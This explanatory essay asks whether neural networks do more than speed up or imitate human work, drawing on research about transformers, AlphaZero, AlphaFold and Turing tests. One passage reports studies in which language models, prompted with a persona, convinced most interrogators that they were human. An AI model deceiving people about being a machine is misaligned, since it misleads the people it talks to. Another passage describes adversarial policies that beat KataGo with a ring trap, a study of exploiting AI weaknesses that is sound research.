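# Can neural networks do more than speed up or imitate human work?

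## The claim and the two kinds of program it compares

Neural networks are computer systems whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers adjusted by training on data. They have dominated artificial intelligence (AI) research since the early 2010s, but people disagree about what their successes mean. One sceptical view is that in every success the machine either does a task people can already do, only faster, or imitates human behaviour using rules of thumb that reproduce its surface features. On this view, neither amounts to general intelligence, a disputed term that for now can mean competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones.

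Set out as an argument, the position runs as follows:

1. Every current AI system either speeds up what people can already do or imitates people heuristically.
2. Speeding up what people can do is not general intelligence.
3. Imitating people heuristically is not general intelligence.
4. So current AI systems give little evidence of general intelligence.

This numbered version is a reconstruction of a view that circulates in looser forms, and its wording is not taken from any particular writer. To reach the conclusion, a defender has to add that neither speed nor imitation leads to general intelligence, because a system without it can still be evidence about how far off it is.

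The argument can fail in two ways. First, some system may fit neither description. For example, a single network that found a correct procedure no person had supplied or demonstrated would be enough to make premise 1 false as stated.

The other is that "speeding up" or "imitating heuristically" includes more than the words suggest. A heuristic gives the right answer in many cases but not all, while an algorithm gives the right answer for every input in a stated class. Imitation concerns what a system's output has to match, not how the system produces it. A machine could match people's answers to sums by adding the numbers. The argument works only if "imitating people heuristically" keeps one meaning throughout. If the phrase covers only systems that match human output by imperfect rules of thumb, premise 3 is plausible, but premise 1 becomes a factual claim about the inside of every current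 system, which has to be checked. If it covers anything trained on human text, premise 1 is true of most language models almost by definition, but premise 3 is no longer obvious.

### Earlier objections

The parts of the claim are older than the systems it is now applied to. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued, in a RAND Corporation paper comparing AI research to alchemy, that early successes on simple tasks had given way to stagnation, and that human thought relies on abilities that step-by-step programs lack. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The New Yorker* in 2012, and has repeated since, that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, did not by itself provide reasoning or a grasp of causes. In 2019 the researcher Jessica Taylor argued that social and financial incentives push people towards forecasts of human-level AI that are too early, and she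 relied on Marcus for the technical case.

Dreyfus wrote about programs that followed rules written by people, while Marcus wrote about networks trained on data. The two-part claim combines their objections and assumes that a machine either carries out human instructions quickly or learns to imitate people. All three writers also considered systems far less capable than those of 2026, so their examples are weak evidence about present ones.

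### One small task, written and learned

A conventional program is a procedure whose steps a person wrote and can read. Take the task of telling whether the brackets in a string balance. "(())()" balances. "())(" does not, although it contains two brackets of each kind, because the second closing bracket has nothing to close. In the programming language Python a correct procedure takes a few lines:

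```
def balanced(s):
    depth = 0
    for c in s:
        if c == "(":
            depth = depth + 1
        else:
            depth = depth - 1
        if depth < 0:
            return False
    return depth == 0
```

The program reads from left to right and counts how many brackets are open. If the count ever drops below zero, or ends above it, the string does not balance. This algorithm is correct for any bracket string that fits in memory.

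A simpler rule would be a heuristic that checks only whether the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Of the 256 strings of eight brackets, 70 have equal numbers but only 14 balance, so the heuristic is wrong on 56 strings and right on the other 200, or 78%. A program that always answered "no" would be right on 242. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which strings the tester picks, and a program can score highly without examining the string at all.

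To get a neural network to do the same job, the programmer turns each bracket into a short list of numbers and chooses a general-purpose formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of writing the counting step. The network multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results, and passes them through a simple non-linear function (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero). It repeats this over several layers. The last layer produces a number between 0 and 1, which the programmer treats as the probability that the string balances. The parameters start out random, so the network's first answers are random too.

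Training then uses a collection of strings with correct labels. For each string the programmer measures the error with a loss function, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the network gives 0.30 to "balanced" for a string that does balance, the loss is 1.20. At 0.35 it would be 1.05. For every parameter, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved slightly, and a method called backpropagation computes all these rates together. The training program then moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

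θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of rates and η for the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent. After many thousands of repetitions, the network usually gives high probability to correct labels. If training went well, it also does so for strings outside the training set, which is called generalisation.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, ran a similar experiment with transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. At each character in a string, the networks had to label the string so far as balanced, unbalanced but still possible to complete, or impossible to complete. The best of four small transformers reached 99.67% accuracy on new strings with one kind of bracket, and the best of another four reached 99.85% with two kinds. A slightly noisy counter or a very good heuristic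 would produce such scores, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which one the networks learned.

A language model learns in the same way, but its task is to predict the next token in a text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, so nobody has to label the text. To produce text, the system picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. A model trained on balanced bracket strings would have to give the end of the string a low probability after "(()" and a higher one after "(())". Counting open brackets is one way to do this, and training equally rewards any other method that predicts as well. Developers of current models usually add further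 stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes and needs no example of the right action.

Language models are said to imitate people because people wrote most of the text they are trained to predict. Next-token prediction sets a target and a measure of error, but it does not determine how the model computes its predictions.

### Written programs inside a transformer

The written program and the trained network differ in origin, but they aren't necessarily different kinds of thing, because a transformer can also hold a program that a person wrote.

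A transformer processes all positions of its input at once. It keeps a list of numbers for each position, and each layer updates these lists in two stages. In the attention stage, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, where each weight depends on the contents of the two positions involved. Each layer usually has several of these averaging units, called heads, side by side. In the feed-forward stage, a small network transforms each position's list separately. A transformer has no loop that can run for as long as the input requires, so the Python program above cannot be translated directly into one.

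Weiss and colleagues designed a programming language, RASP, whose only operations are ones that a transformer can carry out. "Select" marks which positions each position should draw on, "aggregate" averages the values found there, and element-wise operations do arithmetic at each position on its own. Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head, and element-wise operations to the feed-forward stage. The bracket program in RASP replaces the running count with a running share. Every position works out what fraction of the brackets up to that point are opening ones, what fraction are closing ones, and the difference. For "())(" this gives:

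| Position | Bracket | Share of "(" so far | Share of ")" so far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | ) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | ) | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| 4 | ( | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The difference is the old count divided by the position, so it has the same sign as the count. Another averaging step checks whether any position is negative, and one more reads the value at the last position. Here the last value is zero but position 3 is negative, so the string does not balance. Weiss and colleagues give a version for two kinds of bracket, each balanced independently, that fits into two layers with three attention heads in total.

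Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a program needs, but not the parameters. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) supplied them with *Tracr*, a compiler that translates a RASP program into a complete set of transformer parameters. Tracr first lists every value that each step of the program could take. It turns element-wise steps into feed-forward blocks that act as lookup tables or piecewise approximations, and select-aggregate steps into attention heads. Then it assigns these blocks and heads to layers and reserves separate slots for each variable in the lists of numbers that pass through the network. The compiled program for the running share of a token "x" uses 14 slots, of which 12 hold the input, one records whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the answer. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, after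 rewriting a few of the programs, and a checker for any chosen number of bracket types.

The result is a transformer that runs by the same matrix multiplications as a trained model, but a person determined every step and can point to the number that stores each variable. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes another symbolic language, modelled on psychological theories of rule-following, that also compiles into a transformer. We therefore can't infer that a system works by rules of thumb merely because it is a neural network.

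Compiled models don't support a stronger claim than that. RASP maps an input sequence to a definite output sequence, whereas a language model outputs probabilities. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model with Tracr. Compiled networks also differ from trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they often have more layers than they need and a much larger set of slots.

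### What a transformer can compute in one pass, and in many

Some problems cannot be solved in a single pass through the network, whatever its parameters. The proofs treat the transformer as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate tests whether at least (or at most) a given number of its inputs are on. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with constant depth and a size that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Bracket checking is in TC0 because threshold gates can count.

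*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if its arithmetic precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A longer input adds positions to process in parallel, but it does not add layers. Earlier work had proved that transformers can compute anything a computer can, but those proofs assumed infinitely precise numbers.

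Some ordinary problems probably lie outside TC0. Suppose five cups stand in a row and each instruction in a long list rearranges them. Working out the final order seems to require going through the instructions one by one, or at least combining them in successive rounds whose number grows with the length of the list. Solving systems of linear equations is another example. These results depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal also limit their claim to exact solutions and sufficiently long inputs, so a real transformer may handle short cases. The limits don't apply to a model that reads its own earlier output.

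Language models do read their own output, and this changes the result. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer, and each token of it costs another pass through the network. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what different amounts of intermediate text add for an input of length n:

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
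|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, the cup problem included; at most the context-sensitive languages |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results come from a construction in which the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and writes one token for each step of the machine. Memory is the difficult part, because the network has to find the right earlier token each time. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by letting an attention head pick out an earlier position through an exact match between two numbers. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised version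 of one standard component, but the upper limits hold without these assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely to be impractical. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues for finite-precision arithmetic, where a chain of thought again lets a constant-depth transformer solve problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

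He, Fan and colleagues tested the theory on trained networks in a preprint, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026). One of their tasks is a version of the cup problem that uses the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. They put the best accuracy a single pass could reach on long inputs at one in sixty, the same as guessing. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each instruction solved every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased that text before the answer, accuracy fell to the guessing rate. Networks trained to answer at once did well only on inputs that were short relative to the network's number of layers. The researchers also erased the chains of thought of existing reasoning models on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. This last result is weaker evidence about the problems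 themselves, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on them, and a model trained to write out its reasoning may just be bad at answering without it.

These results matter for the word "heuristic" in premise 1. If a problem lies outside TC0, a transformer that must answer in one pass will get some long inputs wrong, so it computes at best a heuristic for the full problem, whether gradient descent or a compiler produced its parameters. Enough intermediate text removes this obstacle for every problem in P. The theory therefore gives no general reason why a transformer that writes before it answers should be limited to heuristics, but it doesn't guarantee that any actual model has got beyond them.

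### What training finds

A proof that suitable parameters exist does not show that gradient descent will reach them. Even in very small networks, training can miss a solution that the network can represent. Weiss and colleagues compared programs they had written with transformers trained on the same tasks. For reversing a string, one attention head in the trained network matched the program and another did not. The program spreads attention evenly over the whole string to work out its length, but the second head favoured the last position.

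The sorting result was more surprising. The written program needs two layers, but trained transformers with only one averaged 99.0% accuracy. They appeared to exploit the small alphabet by counting how often each symbol occurred and using the totals to fill in the output. This method is correct for every string over a fixed alphabet, so it is also an algorithm, though a different one from the program Weiss and colleagues wrote.

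Lindner and colleagues saw something similar when they started from a compiled program. They fixed a sorting network's parameters and used gradient descent only to compress its variables into fewer slots, penalizing departures from the original at any layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its internal values no longer closely matched the original's (the average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is full agreement). The original had a separate slot for each possible destination of a symbol, while the compressed version seemed to store the destination as a single number.

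Transformers can be trained to follow a hand-written solution if the training is designed to guide them to it. On three of the harder tasks, including sorting, Weiss and colleagues also penalised attention patterns that differed from the program's, and the transformers learned similar patterns with over 99% accuracy. Without such help, the length of the program may be a rough guide to how easily a transformer will learn the task. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) treats functions with short programs in a restricted version of RASP as easy for a transformer to represent, and found that transformers tended to handle new input lengths on tasks that have such programs and not on others. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) is more doubtful that a short program makes a task easy to learn. A large network with random initial parameters mixes many computations together, and gradient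 descent has to find one that already helps before it can strengthen that computation.

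## Doing what people can do, only faster

Whether an AI system merely speeds up what people can do depends on what "can do" means. The phrase has at least three readings:

- On the clerk reading, people can do a task if a clerk with written instructions, paper and unlimited time could compute the result by hand.
- On the known-method reading, people can do a task if somebody has worked out a method for it, even if no person could finish the work in a lifetime.
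- On the achievement reading, people can do a task if some person gets the same result in practice, even if more slowly.

### The human clerk

The clerk reading makes the speed claim true of every computer program. In the paper that founded the theory of computation, Turing (1936) compared a man computing a real number to a machine with a finite number of internal states. The machine works through a table of simple instructions, such as reading a symbol, writing another and changing its state. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Turing argued that such machines can do anything a human being can do when carrying out a definite method. The speed claim depends on the converse, that a person could do anything such a machine does. This is easy to grant, because a clerk with the table in front of him could carry out each step.

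The clerk could also run a neural network by hand, since a pass through one is only arithmetic, and he could toss a coin where a program needs chance. With enough paper, he could work out the next move of any chess program or the next word of any language model. He could do the same for a program with general intelligence, if one is possible on a digital computer. On this reading, premise 2 is no longer plausible, because "only speeding up what people can do" would describe both a pocket calculator and a generally intelligent program.

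The clerk also needs no skill at the task. Someone who had never seen a chessboard could calculate a champion's move without knowing that the symbols stood for pieces.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is probably the best example of a machine doing what people can do, only faster. IBM usually says it examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who examined one position a second, without sleeping, would need a little over six years to match one second of its work, and more than 1,100 years to match three minutes of its work on a single move.

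People wrote the method that Deep Blue carried out. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain how such programs work, using the open-source program Stockfish as their example. Stockfish describes each position by features that people chose, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. To choose a move, it looks ahead through possible continuations and passes the scores back to the current position, assuming that each player will pick their best move. Alpha-beta pruning lets it skip the remaining replies to a move once it has found one that refutes it. Other handwritten rules determine which lines it searches more deeply.

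Deep Blue therefore fits the known-method reading well. It nearly fits the achievement reading too, because it beat Kasparov by only 3½ points to 2½ over six games, so the best human player had nearly reached the same standard. But Kasparov used a different method, not a slower version of Deep Blue's. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, while a leading chess engine of 2018 searched tens of millions. The word "faster" fits a comparison between Deep Blue and a clerk working through its program better than one between Deep Blue and a chess player.

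The known-method reading is meaningful only if it is limited to methods that some real computer could complete. A method for perfect chess, for example, is easy to state. A computer would follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and work backwards. But *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷, and visiting each one once at Deep Blue's speed would take about 10³¹ years. If a method like this counted as known, no chess program could ever go beyond what people can do, however well it played.

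### AlphaZero and self-play

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without any examples of human play. Unlike chess models trained on records of human games, it started from the rules alone and produced its own training data by playing against itself. The procedure that Silver and colleagues describe is a loop:

1. The network starts with random parameters. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move, the list **p**, and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
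2. Before each move, the program searches. It follows many imagined continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried. How often the search visits each move gives a second list of probabilities, **π**.
3. The program picks a move according to **π** and then does the same for the other side until the game ends. The rules of the game determine the actual result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
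4. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that v moves closer to z and **p** moves closer to **π**.
5. The program plays new games with the updated network.

The loss for each position is

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where the last term discourages large parameters. Suppose the network estimated the result at 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. The first term is then 0.8², or 0.64. Suppose also that the network gave three possible moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that after looking ahead the search gave them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The middle term is 1.14, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. The search usually chooses better than the network alone, because it has looked further. Training builds part of that improvement into the network, and the next search starts from better guesses. The network does learn to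 imitate something here, but what it imitates is the output of its own search.

In the full evaluation of 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. It examined about 60 thousand positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. The chess site chess24 reported that AlphaZero still came out ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and lost overall only when it had a thirtieth. With a tenth of the time, it chose better moves after examining about 10,000 times fewer positions.

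According to ChessBase's *the full alphazero paper is published at long last*, critics of an earlier match in 2017 objected that AlphaZero ran on a "supercomputer" and that Stockfish's settings had crippled it. For the 2018 matches, Silver and colleagues gave Stockfish the same number of processor cores as in the computer chess championship it had won. They also tested AlphaZero against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings. AlphaZero won all these matches. Because AlphaZero runs each position through a large network on specialised chips, the number of positions doesn't measure how much work it did. It may well have done as much arithmetic as Stockfish, but its advantage didn't come from looking at more positions.

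A defender of the speed claim could reply that, in training, AlphaZero did what people do when they practise, only faster. It played millions of games, and a person playing non-stop, at an hour per game, would need 114 years to play one million. But if "speeding up" includes learning a skill from scratch, premise 2 is again much weaker, because a machine that could learn any human skill quickly could reasonably be called generally intelligent. AlphaZero is not such a machine. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and according to the 2018 account, systems with one highly developed skill often fail when the task changes even slightly.

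Another reply is that people did know a method, because they wrote the learning procedure, including the rules, the network design, the search and the loss function. But that procedure is a method for producing a player, and nobody could have written down the player it produced. If writing the learning procedure counted as knowing the player's method, people would already know the method of every trained system, including any generally intelligent one.

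Go is a clearer counterexample than chess, because people had already written chess programs that beat every human player. *Learning to Play* reports that no scientist found successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn the necessary knowledge from game records or self-play. Strong human players could not turn their skill into a program of comparable strength. AlphaZero's play in Go therefore refutes the speed claim on the known-method reading. It also refutes the claim on the achievement reading, because after 30 hours of training AlphaZero was already stronger than the version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

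Much of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar to chess players. It independently found the twelve most popular human openings. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many close correspondences between the network's internal activity and concepts that chess players use, although the network had never seen a human game. A sceptic could conclude that AlphaZero rediscovered human chess and then calculated more accurately.

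### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

One way to test that interpretation is to look for ideas in AlphaZero that strong players lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They point out that a machine can surpass people through computing power alone, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or knowledge that people don't have. Their study concerns the last two.

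They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with inferior lines its search had considered. They then used an optimisation procedure to look for a simple direction along which the chosen line always scored at least as high as the inferior ones. This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar.

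Schut and colleagues filtered the candidate concepts in two ways. They first checked whether another program could learn each concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on less than a fifth of the relevant best moves, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on other positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct each remaining concept more accurately than patterns from human games could, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

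Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. He then studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines, without verbal explanation. Finally, he solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
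| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the scores rose from 25% to 47%. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle the grandmaster moved his bishop directly to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakened the black king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised them. One grandmaster called another idea of this kind useful but "not natural".

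The teaching result is weaker than it looks in the table. Only four players took part, each with different concepts. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so the second set may simply have been easier. Schut and colleagues note that the players may just have learned to look for strange moves, though they doubt this matters much for people who look for such moves professionally. Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure, because AlphaZero can be wrong.

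The scores before teaching, however, matter more for the speed claim. Some of the best players in the world, with time to analyse, missed three quarters of AlphaZero's choices. If those choices were as good as AlphaZero's record suggests, people had not matched them in practice. The players could learn some of them afterwards, but the claim is about what people can already do. Similarly, mathematicians may be able to follow a machine-found proof that they could not have found themselves.

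### Where superhuman Go programs fail

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that self-play does not give a machine everything a human expert knows. They trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by a procedure much like AlphaZero's. The adversary could feed positions to KataGo's network and see the output, but it couldn't inspect the parameters. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

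In Go, players surround territory and capture groups of stones by enclosing them completely. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring and then encloses the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before it loses the group. More searching helps KataGo somewhat. A "visit" in this table is one step of its search:

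| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it, but people can learn its trick. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied its games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even when the program started with nine extra stones, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

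KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08%, from ring positions. A network trained this way, using only 32 visits per move, won all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports two further rounds. Another version of the ring attack won 65% of games against a KataGo network from December 2023. After the developers added more such positions to the training data, a new adversary won 56% against a network from May 2024, even though that network made 65,536 visits per move. The rings had grown larger and less regular, but people could still handle them easily.

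These results support one part of the sceptical claim. What KataGo learned about the survival of groups is a heuristic, because it works in most positions but fails badly in a class of positions that amateurs understand. The results don't support the speed claim, because a program that did what human players do, only faster, wouldn't lose to a plan that human players can anticipate. KataGo isn't imitating people when it fails either, since it learned from its own games. Its heuristic came from neither human instructions nor human examples, a possibility that the two-part claim omits. KataGo is still stronger in ordinary games than any person has been, but it can't do everything that people can do at the board.

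### Protein structures

AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, tests the two-part claim on a problem that, unlike games, has neither rules invented by people nor a large body of human expertise. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Laboratories determine these shapes by physical methods such as X-ray crystallography, which can take months or years for a single protein. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and related sequences from other organisms. In the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have not yet made public, its median score was about 92 out of 100. Researchers in the field consider scores of around 90 comparable in accuracy to experimental results.

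Imitation poorly describes how AlphaFold learned to do this. Biochemists could recognise some local patterns in a sequence, but nobody could read a sequence and write down the folded protein's coordinates, so there was no human skill to copy. DeepMind trained the network mainly on structures that people had measured in laboratories, which are data about molecules rather than examples of human behaviour.

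The claim that neural networks only do what people can do, but faster, fits AlphaFold under one definition of its task. Laboratories could already find the structure of a protein, and AlphaFold often gives a similar answer in minutes. If the task is to find the structure by any means, AlphaFold does faster what people had already achieved, at least for proteins that laboratories can handle. If the task is to infer the structure from sequences alone, no person had achieved it with comparable accuracy. AlphaFold also differs from laboratory work in more than speed, since it doesn't need a physical sample of the protein.

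On the known-method reading, the sceptic can point to two earlier approaches. Physicists can simulate the forces between atoms, but by 2020 such simulations had folded only small, fast-folding proteins. Biologists had also noticed that two positions in a chain often touch if they tend to change together across species, and earlier programs had used this clue with moderate success. AlphaFold uses the same kind of evidence, so people supplied an important idea, but the procedure for turning that evidence into accurate structures for most proteins came from training. To that extent, AlphaFold refutes the claim on this reading.

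By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times the number of structures that laboratories had determined. AlphaFold 3 extended the method in 2024 to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules. As of 2026, predicting the shape of a single well-folded protein is routine, and biologists often get a prediction before planning an experiment. But in the 2024 round of CASP, predictions were much less reliable for RNA and for molecules that switch between several shapes. Laboratory measurements remain the standard for checking all of these predictions.

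## Surface behaviour and what conversation tests can show

The other half of the sceptical claim is that AI systems merely imitate the surface of human behaviour. Surface behaviour is what an observer sees a system say or do, as distinct from the process that produced it. In a typed conversation, the surface is the words on the screen, which could come from thought, a simple trick or a list of prepared answers.

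In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their surface behaviour. In his imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing wanted to replace the question "can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with one that an experiment could answer. Typing hides the machine's appearance and voice but still lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. His argument, as summarised in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), is that if people cannot tell the two apart, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

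Turing did not think a machine had to pass the test to be intelligent. He accepted that a machine might fail because it thought very differently from a person, but this didn't trouble him as long as some machine could pass. His criterion was whether interrogators would go wrong as often with a machine as they did when a man pretended to be a woman. The figure often mistaken for his pass mark, fooling 30% of interrogators for five minutes, comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, according to *Who are you?* (2026).

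### ELIZA

The clearest case of imitation without competence is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. The philosopher Ned Block describes its rules in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). ELIZA finds the highest-ranked keyword in the user's sentence and gives a reply attached to that word. Some replies are fixed sentences, and others reuse part of the user's sentence after swapping words such as "you" and "I". The program also stores some sentences containing "my" and has a few all-purpose replies for when nothing else applies.

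Suppose a user types "My sister thinks I work too much", and the rules rank "sister" above "I". The program replies "Tell me more about your family" and stores the user's sentence. If the user then types "You sound just like her", the word "you" triggers a template, and the program asks "What makes you think I sound just like her?" The user's next message, "It has rained all week", contains no keyword, so the program goes back to the stored sentence, swaps the pronouns and replies "Earlier you said your sister thinks you work too much".

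The last reply looks as if the program has noticed the user avoiding a painful subject, but no step in the program depends on what a word means. Weizenbaum wrote every step, and if the user had typed "The word sister has six letters", the program would have answered "Tell me more about your family". Even so, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately. Block adds that ELIZA rarely fools people for long if they set out to explore what it can do.

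### Language models in the Turing test

Jones and Bergen, who first released their results in 2025, ran the test with current language models and used ELIZA as a check on the interrogators. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

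Every language model received a prompt telling it that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also gave it recent news and details of the game. In some games a "persona" prompt added instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human:

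| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50%. Interrogators weren't simply guessing, because they usually recognised ELIZA as a machine. Jones and Bergen conclude that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass when they have a persona. Interrogators gave fewer correct answers about GPT-4.5 than they would have by tossing a coin. Strictly speaking, this means they could tell it from the people it competed with, but they took the difference as a sign that the machine was the human.

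Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and conversations that always lasted 15 minutes. The median conversation was 22 messages long. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5. With the persona prompt, interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, against 17% for ELIZA. They did not test either model without the persona prompt, so it remains unclear whether GPT-5 needs it.

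Other experiments also found that people do only a little better than chance. *Who are you?* cites a version in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with a single partner. When the partner was a machine, they recognised it 60% of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants correctly distinguished real group discussions from ones written by language models 61% of the time, and longer discussions didn't help them overall. These tests used ordinary participants. Jones and Bergen suggest that experts, people with money at stake or people who had practised with feedback might do better, and that conversations of an hour or more would be a harder test.

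### What the persona prompt changed

The persona prompt did not change GPT-4.5's parameters, so the model had the same learned facts and skills with or without it. Yet its success rate rose from 36% without the prompt to 73% with it. The test must therefore be sensitive to something other than knowledge or reasoning ability. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how closely a conversation fits the interrogator's idea of how people talk, and how much it differs from their idea of how an AI talks.

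The interrogators' questions support this interpretation. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was the style of the writing. They were unusually accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it did not know something. Some thought ELIZA was human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Turing expected interrogators to ask about chess and arithmetic, but in 2025 perfect answers to such questions would have revealed that the witness was a machine.

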